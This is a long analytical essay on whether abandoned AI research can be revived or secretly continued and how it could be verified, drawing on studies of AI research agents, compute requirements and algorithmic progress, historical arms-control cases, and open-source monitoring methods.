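Know-how matters more to a successor who has no weights, or who wants to go beyond them by training a new large model. The code can be copied exactly, but running it on thousands of chips for weeks takes experience. When Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Engineers have to work out whether the cause is a broken chip, a bad batch of data or a flaw in the method, then decide whether to restart, return to an earlier checkpoint or carry on. Some of this knowledge can be written down,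 as in the logbook Meta's engineers kept while training OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, which Meta published. Newer software also handles many faults automatically.

Knowing which ideas to try is harder to write down. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that people in the industry say many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. Researchers at the leading companies have often seen this happen and may have learned which small results to trust. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance AI, which is a small number for a worldwide industry but far more than a few dozen bomb designers.

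These skills will not be lost when one company abandons one project, because its engineers and its rivals will go on training other models. The nuclear power industry keeps some bomb-related skills in use in a similar way. Only knowledge specific to the abandoned project fades, such as which settings failed and why. General skill at large-scale training would start to decay only if nearly everyone stopped, as under a broad ban, and even then most of today's engineers would have decades left to work.

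Relearning is probably also faster in AI than in weapons work. A team with chips can try again the day after an experiment fails, whereas NNSA had to build a plant to make Fogbank again. AI has no comparable case to test this against, because large-scale training is too new for a generation of its engineers to have retired.

### Whether AI agents can replace a lost team

A successor without experienced researchers might use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do research that has no known answer to aim at. They gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two AI papers that were not yet public, so it could not have memorised the answers or found them online. Each paper's authors then graded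 the agent's paper on the same question as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, rented chips for experiments and full access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts. People had to step in only to patch a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of 11 colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix.

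The original authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Each agent had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too early. One had set aside 42 hours for exploring different approaches but settled on a method after five. The other tried several detectors without success and concluded that no detector of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

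The agents also made little use of good advice. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither went back and tried a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. But that agent overspent instead, using up its $3,000 in just over two days.

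Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have graded harshly. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and developers have since released better models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. The results describe agents from mid-2026 and will soon be out of date.

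For a successor, the split between engineering and judgement matters more than the grades. The teams that copied the American bomb knew what they were aiming for but struggled with practical engineering. In AI, agents can now do a good deal of the practical work, at least on a handful of chips, and a successor replicating a published method needs less judgement because the original team has already shown what works. Agents should therefore help more with rebuilding an abandoned system than with taking it further. The experiments did not involve training on thousands of chips, so they don't show whether agents could replace the people who know how to do that.

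### How much computing new methods took

Both people and AI agents need chips to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing such tests have used, to find out whether limiting access to chips would also slow the invention of better methods. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

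He started from two strong open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. He listed 36 innovations that their developers had used in the first, expensive stage of training. For each one, he estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. Where a paper left out the figures, he sometimes got them from its authors.

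The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older Nvidia chips. One H100 running at 40% of its peak could repeat them all in about 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and needed only a brief test. Some still needed many chips. For example, ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model across a large cluster, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

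If a rule had limited every researcher to eight H100s, about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible. Limiting total FLOP to roughly 10²¹, the amount used to train GPT-2, would have had about the same effect. Eight H100s fit in one server and would fall below some proposed thresholds for registering chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

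Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the invention of new methods. His figures may understate or overstate the computing power needed. Papers seldom report failed experiments or the later, larger tests that convinced other companies to adopt a method, so the true amounts used were higher. But the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to economize, so they might have managed with less. He also left out reinforcement learning and anything that closed companies kept secret.

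The computing power that innovations need is also growing. Among those that needed a significant amount, the FLOP used rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware rose about 2.1-fold. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, and a limit of eight chips would then stop far more than half of innovations.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

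A successor with eight H100s may be able to invent a method and still get less out of it than a company with a large cluster would. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied how much improvements in method help at different sizes of training run. They tried to account for an earlier estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues, that such improvements made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

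In one study, researchers removed the improvements in a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to do equally well. Most single improvements saved less than half of the computing. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from an older design, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the combined saving was only 7.9-fold. The total was still below 100-fold after the researchers added estimates from other studies for changes they could not test.

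Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes that are worth more in larger runs. The biggest is the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. Once the part of the error that no model can remove is subtracted, the remaining error of each design falls steadily as computing grows. Write it as a × C^(−α) for the LSTM and b × C^(−β) for the transformer, where C is the computing each uses, a and b are constants, and β is larger than α because the transformer improves faster. Setting the two errors equal shows how many times less computing the transformer needs to match an LSTM trained with computing C:

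saving = (a ÷ b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

Since α/β is less than 1, the saving grows with C. In the experiments, the saving was 7.9-fold for an easy target and 29-fold for a harder one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023 gives a saving of about 352-fold.

The other change was in how developers divided their computing between a bigger model and more text. A 2020 formula from OpenAI put too much computing into model size, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction produced a further 3.7-fold gain in the large training runs of 2023. All the improvements they could account for multiply to a 3,360-fold gain. Because the gains multiply, logarithms are the fair way to compare their shares, and on that measure these two changes make up 88% of the total.

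This depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading model of 2023. A small error in α or β changes the result a lot, but the two changes still made up most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way. They did not test better training data, and they stopped at 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important.

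Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing may substantially slow progress in methods, while Barnett expects limits alone to do little. The transformer shows how both can be partly right. Its inventors needed less than a tenth of the speed of one H100, so a limit of eight H100s would not have stopped them. But the 352-fold saving is for runs of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, over 300 times the computation used in all the inventors' experiments combined. Eight H100s would need nearly seven weeks for one such run, so a developer under the limit could test few ideas at that size and none in much larger runs. The developer might therefore miss an idea that looks mediocre in small tests but excels in large ones.

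### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress means that the same result takes less computing each year. If the requirement starts at C₀ and falls by a factor of g every year, then after t years it is:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

The time until a result needs 100 times less computing is therefore ln(100) ÷ ln(g). A hundredfold drop can change who is able to do the work. The model with 100 billion weights described earlier took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which eight H100s would need 59 years to perform. They could perform a hundredth of that in about seven months.

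Estimates of g vary enormously:

| Yearly gain, g | Years to a hundredfold drop | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 6.2 | Gundlach and colleagues | Known improvements, 2012 to 2023, extrapolated to large runs |
| 3 | 4.2 | Ho and colleagues, as Barnett rounds it | First stage of training, 2012 to 2023 |
| 6 | 2.6 | Epoch AI's benchmark study | Scores on many tests combined |
| 16 | 1.7 | Scher's 2025 essay, low end | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 |
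| 60 | 1.1 | Scher's 2025 essay, high end | The same |

The eight-month halving time mentioned earlier comes from Ho and colleagues, who compared hundreds of language models. It makes g about 2.8. Some economists think even this is too high, because the models with better methods also tended to have more computing power. The figure of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 study in which Epoch AI and others put many tests on a single scale.

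The two highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an essay that Scher published in late 2025 and described as a quick analysis. For each level of ability, he found the model that had reached it with the least computing, and measured how fast that minimum fell. His figures include improvements in the later stages of training, which the older estimates leave out. They also reflect how little computing a latecomer needs to reach a level that someone else has already passed. That is close to a successor's position, but latecomers in those years had the help of published methods and of training text written by stronger models.

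At small scale, the rate may be far lower than any in the table. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain from 2012 to 2023 may have been only 20-fold. That is about 1.3-fold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold drop would take about 17 years.

How much efficiency a successor gains also depends on the method they start with. Today's transformers seem to get more efficient every year relative to LSTMs simply because developers train larger ones, but the same models may show no yearly progress relative to an ordinary transformer. A successor who already uses transformers has already made the gain that comes from switching from LSTMs.

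### Why the rates may not hold after a halt

All of these rates come from years of open competition, when companies hired more researchers, bought more chips and published many of their results. That competition continues when a sponsor abandons a line of research, so the line becomes cheaper to revive even while nobody works on it. Computing also gets cheaper. Barnett cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, so at g = 3 the cost of a result would fall 100-fold in about 3.4 years, compared with 4.2 years if computing prices stayed the same.

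A ban on the whole field would be different. Scher guesses that research effort would drop to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, since most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative. What it would do to g depends on how much each researcher contributes. Let e be the share of effort that remains, and suppose that the pace of progress is proportional to e^λ:

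t = ln(100) ÷ (e^λ × ln(g))

If λ is 1, halving the effort halves the pace. With g = 3 and a tenth of the effort left, a hundredfold drop would take 42 years instead of 4.2. If λ is 0.5, because many researchers were duplicating one another's work, it would take about 13 years. Nobody knows the right value of λ, and these figures only illustrate how much the time depends on it.

Progress from other sources would also stop. If much of the past gain came from ever larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, a limit on the size of runs would end such gains. Latecomers would have no new, stronger models to learn from, though they could still use existing ones.

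Other factors would help the work continue. Researchers short of chips would look for methods that need few of them, which companies with huge clusters have had little reason to do. They could also try ideas that people had thought of but not yet tested. A ban that removed most human researchers would not remove the AI agents already running on open-weight models, and anyone could run as many copies of those agents as their chips allowed. If agents acquire the judgement they lacked in mid-2026, an inspector could infer much less about the speed of the work from the number of people willing to break the law.

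## Arms programmes that were declared ended

A government cannot prove that it has ended a weapons programme just by announcing it. Someone has to check, and arms control has the longest record of such checks. Verification means methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping agreed rules. A covert project is prohibited or officially ended work that someone hides from inspectors. Inspectors have missed such projects and have also raised false alarms about work that had stopped, sometimes in the same country.

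### How nuclear inspectors check

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. These countries declare their uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors measure the material, seal it, film it and check the accounts. The system is known as safeguards, and its basic calculation is simple:

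unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If the result is close to zero, allowing for measurement error, the declared material is probably all there. The calculation can't reveal material that a country never declared. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that the original system repeatedly missed undeclared sites. In every such case, however, the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

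In the 1990s governments negotiated an Additional Protocol to close this gap. According to the Arms Control Association, countries that accept it must declare much more of their nuclear work, and the IAEA gets more power to investigate undeclared sites. Baker counts no known major failures in countries that have accepted the protocol. But few countries are known to have tried to cheat under it, and his count would not include a programme that inspectors missed.

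### The Soviet biological programme

President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks by 1972. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention banning such weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for inspections, but the Americans and Soviets removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). A few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a massive expansion of its own programme.

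The expanded programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Three ministries ran some of the sites, and a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran others. A review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts the total workforce at up to 65,000 between 1928 and 1992.

Officials kept the programme more secret than nuclear weapons because it was illegal under the new convention. Zilinskas thinks that only a few members of the military's General Staff knew about it around 1970 (*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, 2016). Even Biopreparat's managers did not learn how the leadership made its decisions. The country's large medicine and food supplement industry gave Biopreparat a believable cover. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists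 that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same.

The KGB's claim was false, but American agencies had encouraged it. Until 1971 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret American programme continued. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention. The United States had ended its programme in front of reporters but still could not convince the Soviet Union. The Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, while the government was converting them to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial.

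The Soviet Union also continued the American research. Leitenberg writes that virtually every direction its scientists pursued after 1972 could already be seen in the American programme, and that they apparently copied parts of it from carelessly published reports. However, the Soviet programme began in 1928, so its start did not depend on the American programme ending.

Western governments had one major clue in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, in October according to Leitenberg and in March according to Zilinskas. Pasechnik said the programme was ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Zilinskas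 writes elsewhere that the public did not learn Pasechnik's name until 1994.

British and American officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close its biological weapons programme on as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, denied that the programme existed, although Soviet documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that it had continued until March of that year. More defectors then came forward, and Britain and the United States said that September that the work was still going on.

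Russia agreed that month to open its military laboratories, but talks over the visits collapsed in 1996, and three main laboratories were still closed to visitors in 2014. Western aid programmes did get visitors into the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, where they confirmed that the work was now civilian. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again says that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. Outsiders still don't know whether or when the military part of the programme ended.

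### South Korea's unreported experiments

South Korea gave up a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. Between 1979 and 2000, scientists at its atomic energy research institute carried out several experiments without reporting them as required. In 1982 they separated a tiny quantity of plutonium. In 2000 they used lasers to enrich about a fifth of a gram of uranium, far too little for a weapon, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

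About 14 scientists took part in the laser work. The government said that only the institute's president had authorised it and that ministers had not known. The institute was using the same kind of laser for lawful research on other elements, so the equipment itself was not suspicious. No public evidence connects the experiments to the old weapons programme. The case shows that a hidden nuclear project may need only a small team and equipment already in lawful use.

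In 1997, IAEA inspectors found evidence of the plutonium experiment, 15 years after it took place, when samples from a laboratory in Seoul turned out to contain two particles with plutonium in them. The sampling method was fairly new there, so the agency treated the result with caution and did not raise it with South Korea until December 1999. South Korea admitted nothing at first. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and the government acknowledged the experiment in March 2004.

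South Korea twice refused to let inspectors visit the laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. It let them in after its Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004, but would not let them take samples. The protocol also required a much fuller declaration. The institute told its ministry about the laser enrichment only in June 2004, having apparently thought such a small amount could stay hidden, according to Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*. The government told the IAEA in August.

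Inspectors could not fully reconstruct the experiments. South Korean officials said no operating records of the plutonium experiment survived. In 1994 the institute had dismantled the laboratories that made uranium metal, so the IAEA could not confirm how much they had produced. The agency concluded that there was "no indication that the undeclared experiments have continued", which is weaker than saying they had ended. The lawful laser research continued with some of the same equipment.

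### Iran after 2003

Iran stopped part of its nuclear work and continued the rest. The CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* reports that American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. According to the summary in World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons*, the agencies attributed the halt mainly to international pressure after outsiders exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, and thought Iran was at least keeping open the option of developing a weapon.

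The agencies used "weapons programme" to mean weapon design and secret uranium work. They did not count the enrichment Iran had declared as civilian, which it suspended for a time and then resumed. This definition explains some of the anger at the estimate, since producing the nuclear material is the harder part of making a bomb. Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, accepted that Iran might have stopped its weapons programme in 2003 but said it had since continued the programme, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran*.

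The IAEA later concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort on weapons-related work before the end of 2003 and that "some activities took place after 2003", according to the text in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*. The IAEA had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

The organisation outlasted the original project. The IAEA reported in 2011 that staff stayed on in 2003 to write up their results, and that the project's head, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, went on to lead a series of new research bodies. In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of the project's papers from a warehouse in Tehran. The papers include discussions of moving some of the work openly into universities and institutes while keeping other parts secret. It is hard to tell from outside whether a scientist who moves to a university and studies a related subject is continuing the project or only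 keeping skills that a later project could use.

By June 2025 Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, according to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026). On 12 June the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by not cooperating fully over undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. Nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

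Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting. Four Western governments complained that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken series of checks that lets inspectors rely on earlier measurements. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that they still do not know exactly where the plant is.

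Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March 2026 that the uranium at Isfahan was probably still there, since satellites had shown no sign of anyone moving it. The agency also had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. An introduction to the agency's November report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) notes that even if the agency cannot verify the material, this does not prove that Iran diverted it. Tabnak is an Iranian news site, but the point would hold for any country.

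People disagree most about what the strikes did to Iran's know-how. Iran's state-run Press TV argues in *Iran's nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026) that the country's scientific knowledge is institutionalised and that force cannot erase it. Jonathan Ruhe of JINSA, an American institute that supports close military ties with Israel, says in the institute's *Where is Iran's Enriched Uranium Now?* that Iran's scientists and weapons infrastructure were "destroyed or buried".

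Both have an interest in the answer, and both probably overstate their case. Killing experienced designers removes tacit knowledge that is not in their files, but Iran has trained nuclear engineers for decades and still runs a power plant. Ruhe himself says that Iran was equipping two new underground sites before the 2026 war. Nobody outside Iran can measure how much it lost without access to the sites and the people.

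### Iraq and the false alarm

Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre and found nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enrichment in other parts of the same complex. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the United Nations demanded that it give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and sent inspectors with much wider powers. They uncovered the secret nuclear programme within months. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, cite this discovery as one of the main reasons for the Additional Protocol.

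The biological programme took longer to expose. Inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive programme. The following month Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes and was a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a huge collection of documents. Kamel told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991, but governments focused far more on the concealment he had exposed.

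He was largely right about the destruction. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its remaining chemical and biological weapons in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present and without keeping complete records, so inspectors could never fully account for them. In February 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that an Iraqi document had left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for, but he warned members not to conclude that it existed. Britain, the United States and their allies invaded the next month.

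The Butler Review, an official British inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, reported in July 2004. It found that the government's public dossier of September 2002 had left out warnings about how thin the evidence was. Later checks cast doubt on much of what Britain's main human sources had reported. The inquiry found no deliberate distortion, but thought that analysts had overreacted to underestimating Iraq before 1991, so that worst-case estimates gradually became the accepted view.

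One source for the American case was an Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile biological weapons laboratories. The Butler Review judged that the reports Britain had received about such laboratories from a foreign intelligence service were seriously flawed. In 2011 Curveball admitted that he had made the story up.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country with more than 1,000 staff, who could enter any site, read captured files and question imprisoned officials. In its main report, published in autumn 2004 under Charles Duelfer, the group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. Iraq had abandoned its biological programme after UN inspectors supervised the demolition of its main plant in 1996. The searchers found only a small number of old chemical munitions.

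Duelfer's team believed that Saddam wanted to rebuild some of these weapons once sanctions ended, and that he stayed vague about what he had because he wanted to deter Iran. These conclusions depend heavily on what prisoners said about his intentions, so they are less certain than the finding on the weapons. The team also found that the nuclear scientists' expertise decayed after 1991, even though Saddam valued it.

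Iraq's obstruction had seemed to many governments like proof of guilt. But obstruction is informative only if a guilty country obstructs more often than an innocent one. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden programme, that a guilty government would obstruct inspectors 95% of the time, and that an innocent but secretive one would do so 80% of the time. After seeing obstruction, the chance of a hidden programme is:

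(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54%

Saddam's government had several reasons to be secretive even if it had no banned weapons, including fear that inspectors were spying on his personal security. Its years of lying about real weapons had also made its truthful statements hard to believe.

### South Africa's records

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and started a seventh. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered the programme closed. Workers had taken the weapons apart by the time South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and IAEA inspectors arrived that November. De Klerk did not publicly admit until March 1993 that the weapons had existed, so inspectors spent more than a year checking the country's uranium without an official account of what it had been for.

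They could do so because the enrichment plant's operators had kept detailed daily records since the 1970s. Inspectors used these to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, and compared the result with the stock South Africa declared. The first calculations left apparent discrepancies, which further work largely resolved. After de Klerk's speech, inspectors also checked the dismantling records, which documented the uranium's return from the weapons to storage.

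South Africa also gave the inspectors unusually broad access, inviting them to go anywhere at any time as long as they had a reason. They visited the former weapons sites, interviewed staff and watched workers fill two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert with concrete. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found nothing to suggest that the declared stock was incomplete or that parts of the weapons remained.

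South Africa had destroyed the weapon designs before de Klerk's speech, which reduced the risk of theft but left inspectors with less of the programme's history to check. They could manage without the designs because they could answer the most important question from the uranium accounts. The government also wanted them to succeed, since it was trying to end the country's isolation. The case therefore shows what inspectors can confirm when a government cooperates, but it provides little evidence of how they would do without that help.

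Some people sold what they had learned from South Africa's nuclear weapons programme after the state was confirmed to have ended it. In 2004 South African police seized enrichment equipment bound for Libya from an engineering firm near Johannesburg. Some of the businessmen involved had supplied the programme.

### The cases compared

| Case | What was officially over | What continued | Who knew | How it came out | Time hidden |
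|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Biological weapons, banned by the 1972 convention | A larger programme than before | A few leaders knew the whole; tens of thousands worked on parts | A defector, then Yeltsin's admission | 17 years to the defector, 20 to the admission |
| South Korea | Weapons work in the 1970s; unreported nuclear work was also forbidden | Small laboratory experiments, with no known link to the weapons work | About 14 scientists and the institute's head, in the laser case | Samples, open sources and a fuller declaration | 22 years for plutonium, over 4 for the lasers |
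| Iran | A coordinated weapons effort, halted in 2003 | Some activities until 2009; the staff and new research bodies | Senior officials and selected scientists | Intelligence, IAEA inquiries, a stolen archive | About 8 years to the IAEA's detailed account of 2011 |
| Iraq | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, under UN orders from 1991 | A biological plant with a civilian cover until 1996; no active programme found after that | Saddam's inner circle; some generals wrongly thought that weapons remained | Import records, a defector, then a search after the invasion | 4 years for the biological programme |
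| South Africa | Six nuclear weapons, from 1989 | No state programme that inspectors could find | A small political and technical group | The president's own disclosure | About 3 years after the ending |

Tens of thousands of people kept the Soviet programme secret for at least 17 years, far longer than about 14 South Koreans kept theirs, so headcount alone is a poor guide to how long a project can stay hidden. Soviet scientists could not easily leave the country or speak to a free press, most of them saw only part of the work, and many believed that their rivals were doing the same work. Five cases are too few to show how much each of these factors mattered, and they leave out any project that is still secret.

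Pasechnik and Kamel gave invaluable information, but Curveball invented his story. Outsiders can most easily tell a truthful informant from a false one when the information leads to something they can check. Kamel's defection produced documents that inspectors could compare with other evidence. But Pasechnik's account led to years of denials, because Western governments had no right to enter the laboratories he described.

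Inspectors did best when they could compare two independent records of the same activity. In South Korea they compared dust samples with the government's declaration, in Iraq imports with what hospitals needed, and in South Africa a plant's output with its stock. Refusals of access were much less informative. South Korea refused because it was hiding something, though something tiny, while Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it had destroyed nearly everything.

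### Why AI research is harder to trace

Baker thinks nuclear material is unusually easy to track because it is rare and gives off radiation. Producing it is also the hardest step towards a bomb, so inspectors concentrate on it. Allison and Herzog point out that the final step, turning the material into a weapon, can take place in small laboratories with little to see from outside. Inspectors can partly tolerate missing this work, because a weapon design is useless without the material.

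Small-scale AI research falls almost entirely into that blind spot. Eight H100s, enough for about half of the innovations that Barnett examined, draw about as much electricity as a few household ovens. The experiment leaves no physical trace like the two plutonium particles in Seoul. Files and logs may survive, but the owner can delete them and use the chips for other work. If the research produces a useful small model, copying it doesn't require a special plant.

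Training a leading AI model resembles running an enrichment plant, since it needs a large building, a great deal of power and thousands of specialised chips. Baker limits his comparison to work on this scale. He argues that the foreseeable problems of verifying it could be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed, but only if governments first develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets and set up a modest system they can expand later. He also thinks that states are, at least for now, less willing to accept the burden of verification for AI than they were for nuclear weapons.

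Even large AI projects differ from nuclear ones in two ways. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so an undeclared stock is suspicious, while the same chips can run both banned experiments and weather forecasts. The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb also changes slowly, whereas algorithmic progress may, within a few years, allow some dangerous projects to stay below a computing threshold that would catch all of them today.

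Biological weapons are probably the closer comparison for small projects. Biological laboratories have many lawful uses, and a scientist can grow a large quantity of a microbe from a small sample, much as anyone can copy a model's weights. Zilinskas presumes that Russia's closed military institutes still store the microbes from the Soviet programme, and that government archives hold the instructions for producing them. If so, a successor could restart the programme without repeating most of the research. But AI companies would find it harder to match the programme's secrecy, because their staff can travel, change employers and talk to reporters as Soviet scientists could not.

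A developer that abandons dangerous AI research also has to decide what to keep. Deleting the weights, code and training logs prevents their theft, but it may leave the developer in Iraq's position, unable to prove that it destroyed them. Inviting an outside inspector to witness the deletion and keeping a sealed record of past training runs would preserve some proof.

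## Signs of continued work in open sources

Most people who want to know whether an abandoned line of AI research has continued have no right to inspect laboratories, but they can read what researchers, companies and governments publish. Reporters traced Total Information Awareness partly by spotting old project descriptions in new contract documents. An analyst can search for such evidence more systematically, ideally starting before the sponsor abandons the work.

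### Defining the line and recording a baseline

The analyst first decides what would count as the same research, defining it by the combination of its method, authors, datasets and code. A whole subject, such as face recognition, is too broad a definition, and a project name is too narrow because a successor will probably choose a new one. If a new paper shares only one of those four features, the match may be a coincidence. If it has two of the old authors, uses the same unusual dataset and runs on the same code, it almost certainly continues the research.

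From a dozen or so papers that clearly belong, the analyst can search for others by technical terms or by citations. A search by terms misses any paper that uses different words, a limit that Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, point out in the IAEA's own searches. A citation search can find a paper with new vocabulary, but only if its authors cite the old work. Comparing the two results gives a rough estimate of how many relevant papers exist:

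total ≈ (found by terms × found by citations) ÷ found by both

Suppose an analyst finds 60 relevant papers by searching for terms and 50 by following citations, with 40 in both lists. The estimated total is 75. The analyst has found 70 different papers, so about five are missing. The real total is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the two searches are independent, while well-known papers tend to turn up in both.

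The baseline should cover several years before the research was abandoned. It records how many papers appeared each year, who wrote them, where those people worked, how often they updated their code and who funded the work. The analyst should also save copies of the sources, since public documents often disappear.

### What each source reveals

| Source | What it can reveal | Usual timing | What it misses |
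|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Methods, results, authors and their employers | Months after the work if the authors post a draft online; often over a year for a journal | Secret work, much company work, most failures |
| Citations | Who knows the old work and may be building on it | A year or more after the work | People who use a method without citing it |
| Patents | Inventors, owners, technical details | Usually 18 months after the first filing | Methods that a company prefers to keep secret |
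| Code repositories | Who is changing the software, and how | Within days, if the code is public | Private copies |
| Job advertisements | The skills an employer wants, and where | Often before the work starts | Private recruitment; the project behind a vague advertisement |
| Grants | Sponsor, budget, team and aims | Around the start of the work | Company money and secret budgets |
| Procurement notices | What a government wants to buy, and sometimes from whom | Before the work starts | Classified purchases |

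Someone who openly revives an abandoned line of research is likely to leave traces in funding and hiring before publishing results. When a line of research stops, updates to public code often stop first, while papers already under review keep appearing for about a year. A paper count from the first year after an abandonment therefore mostly measures earlier work.

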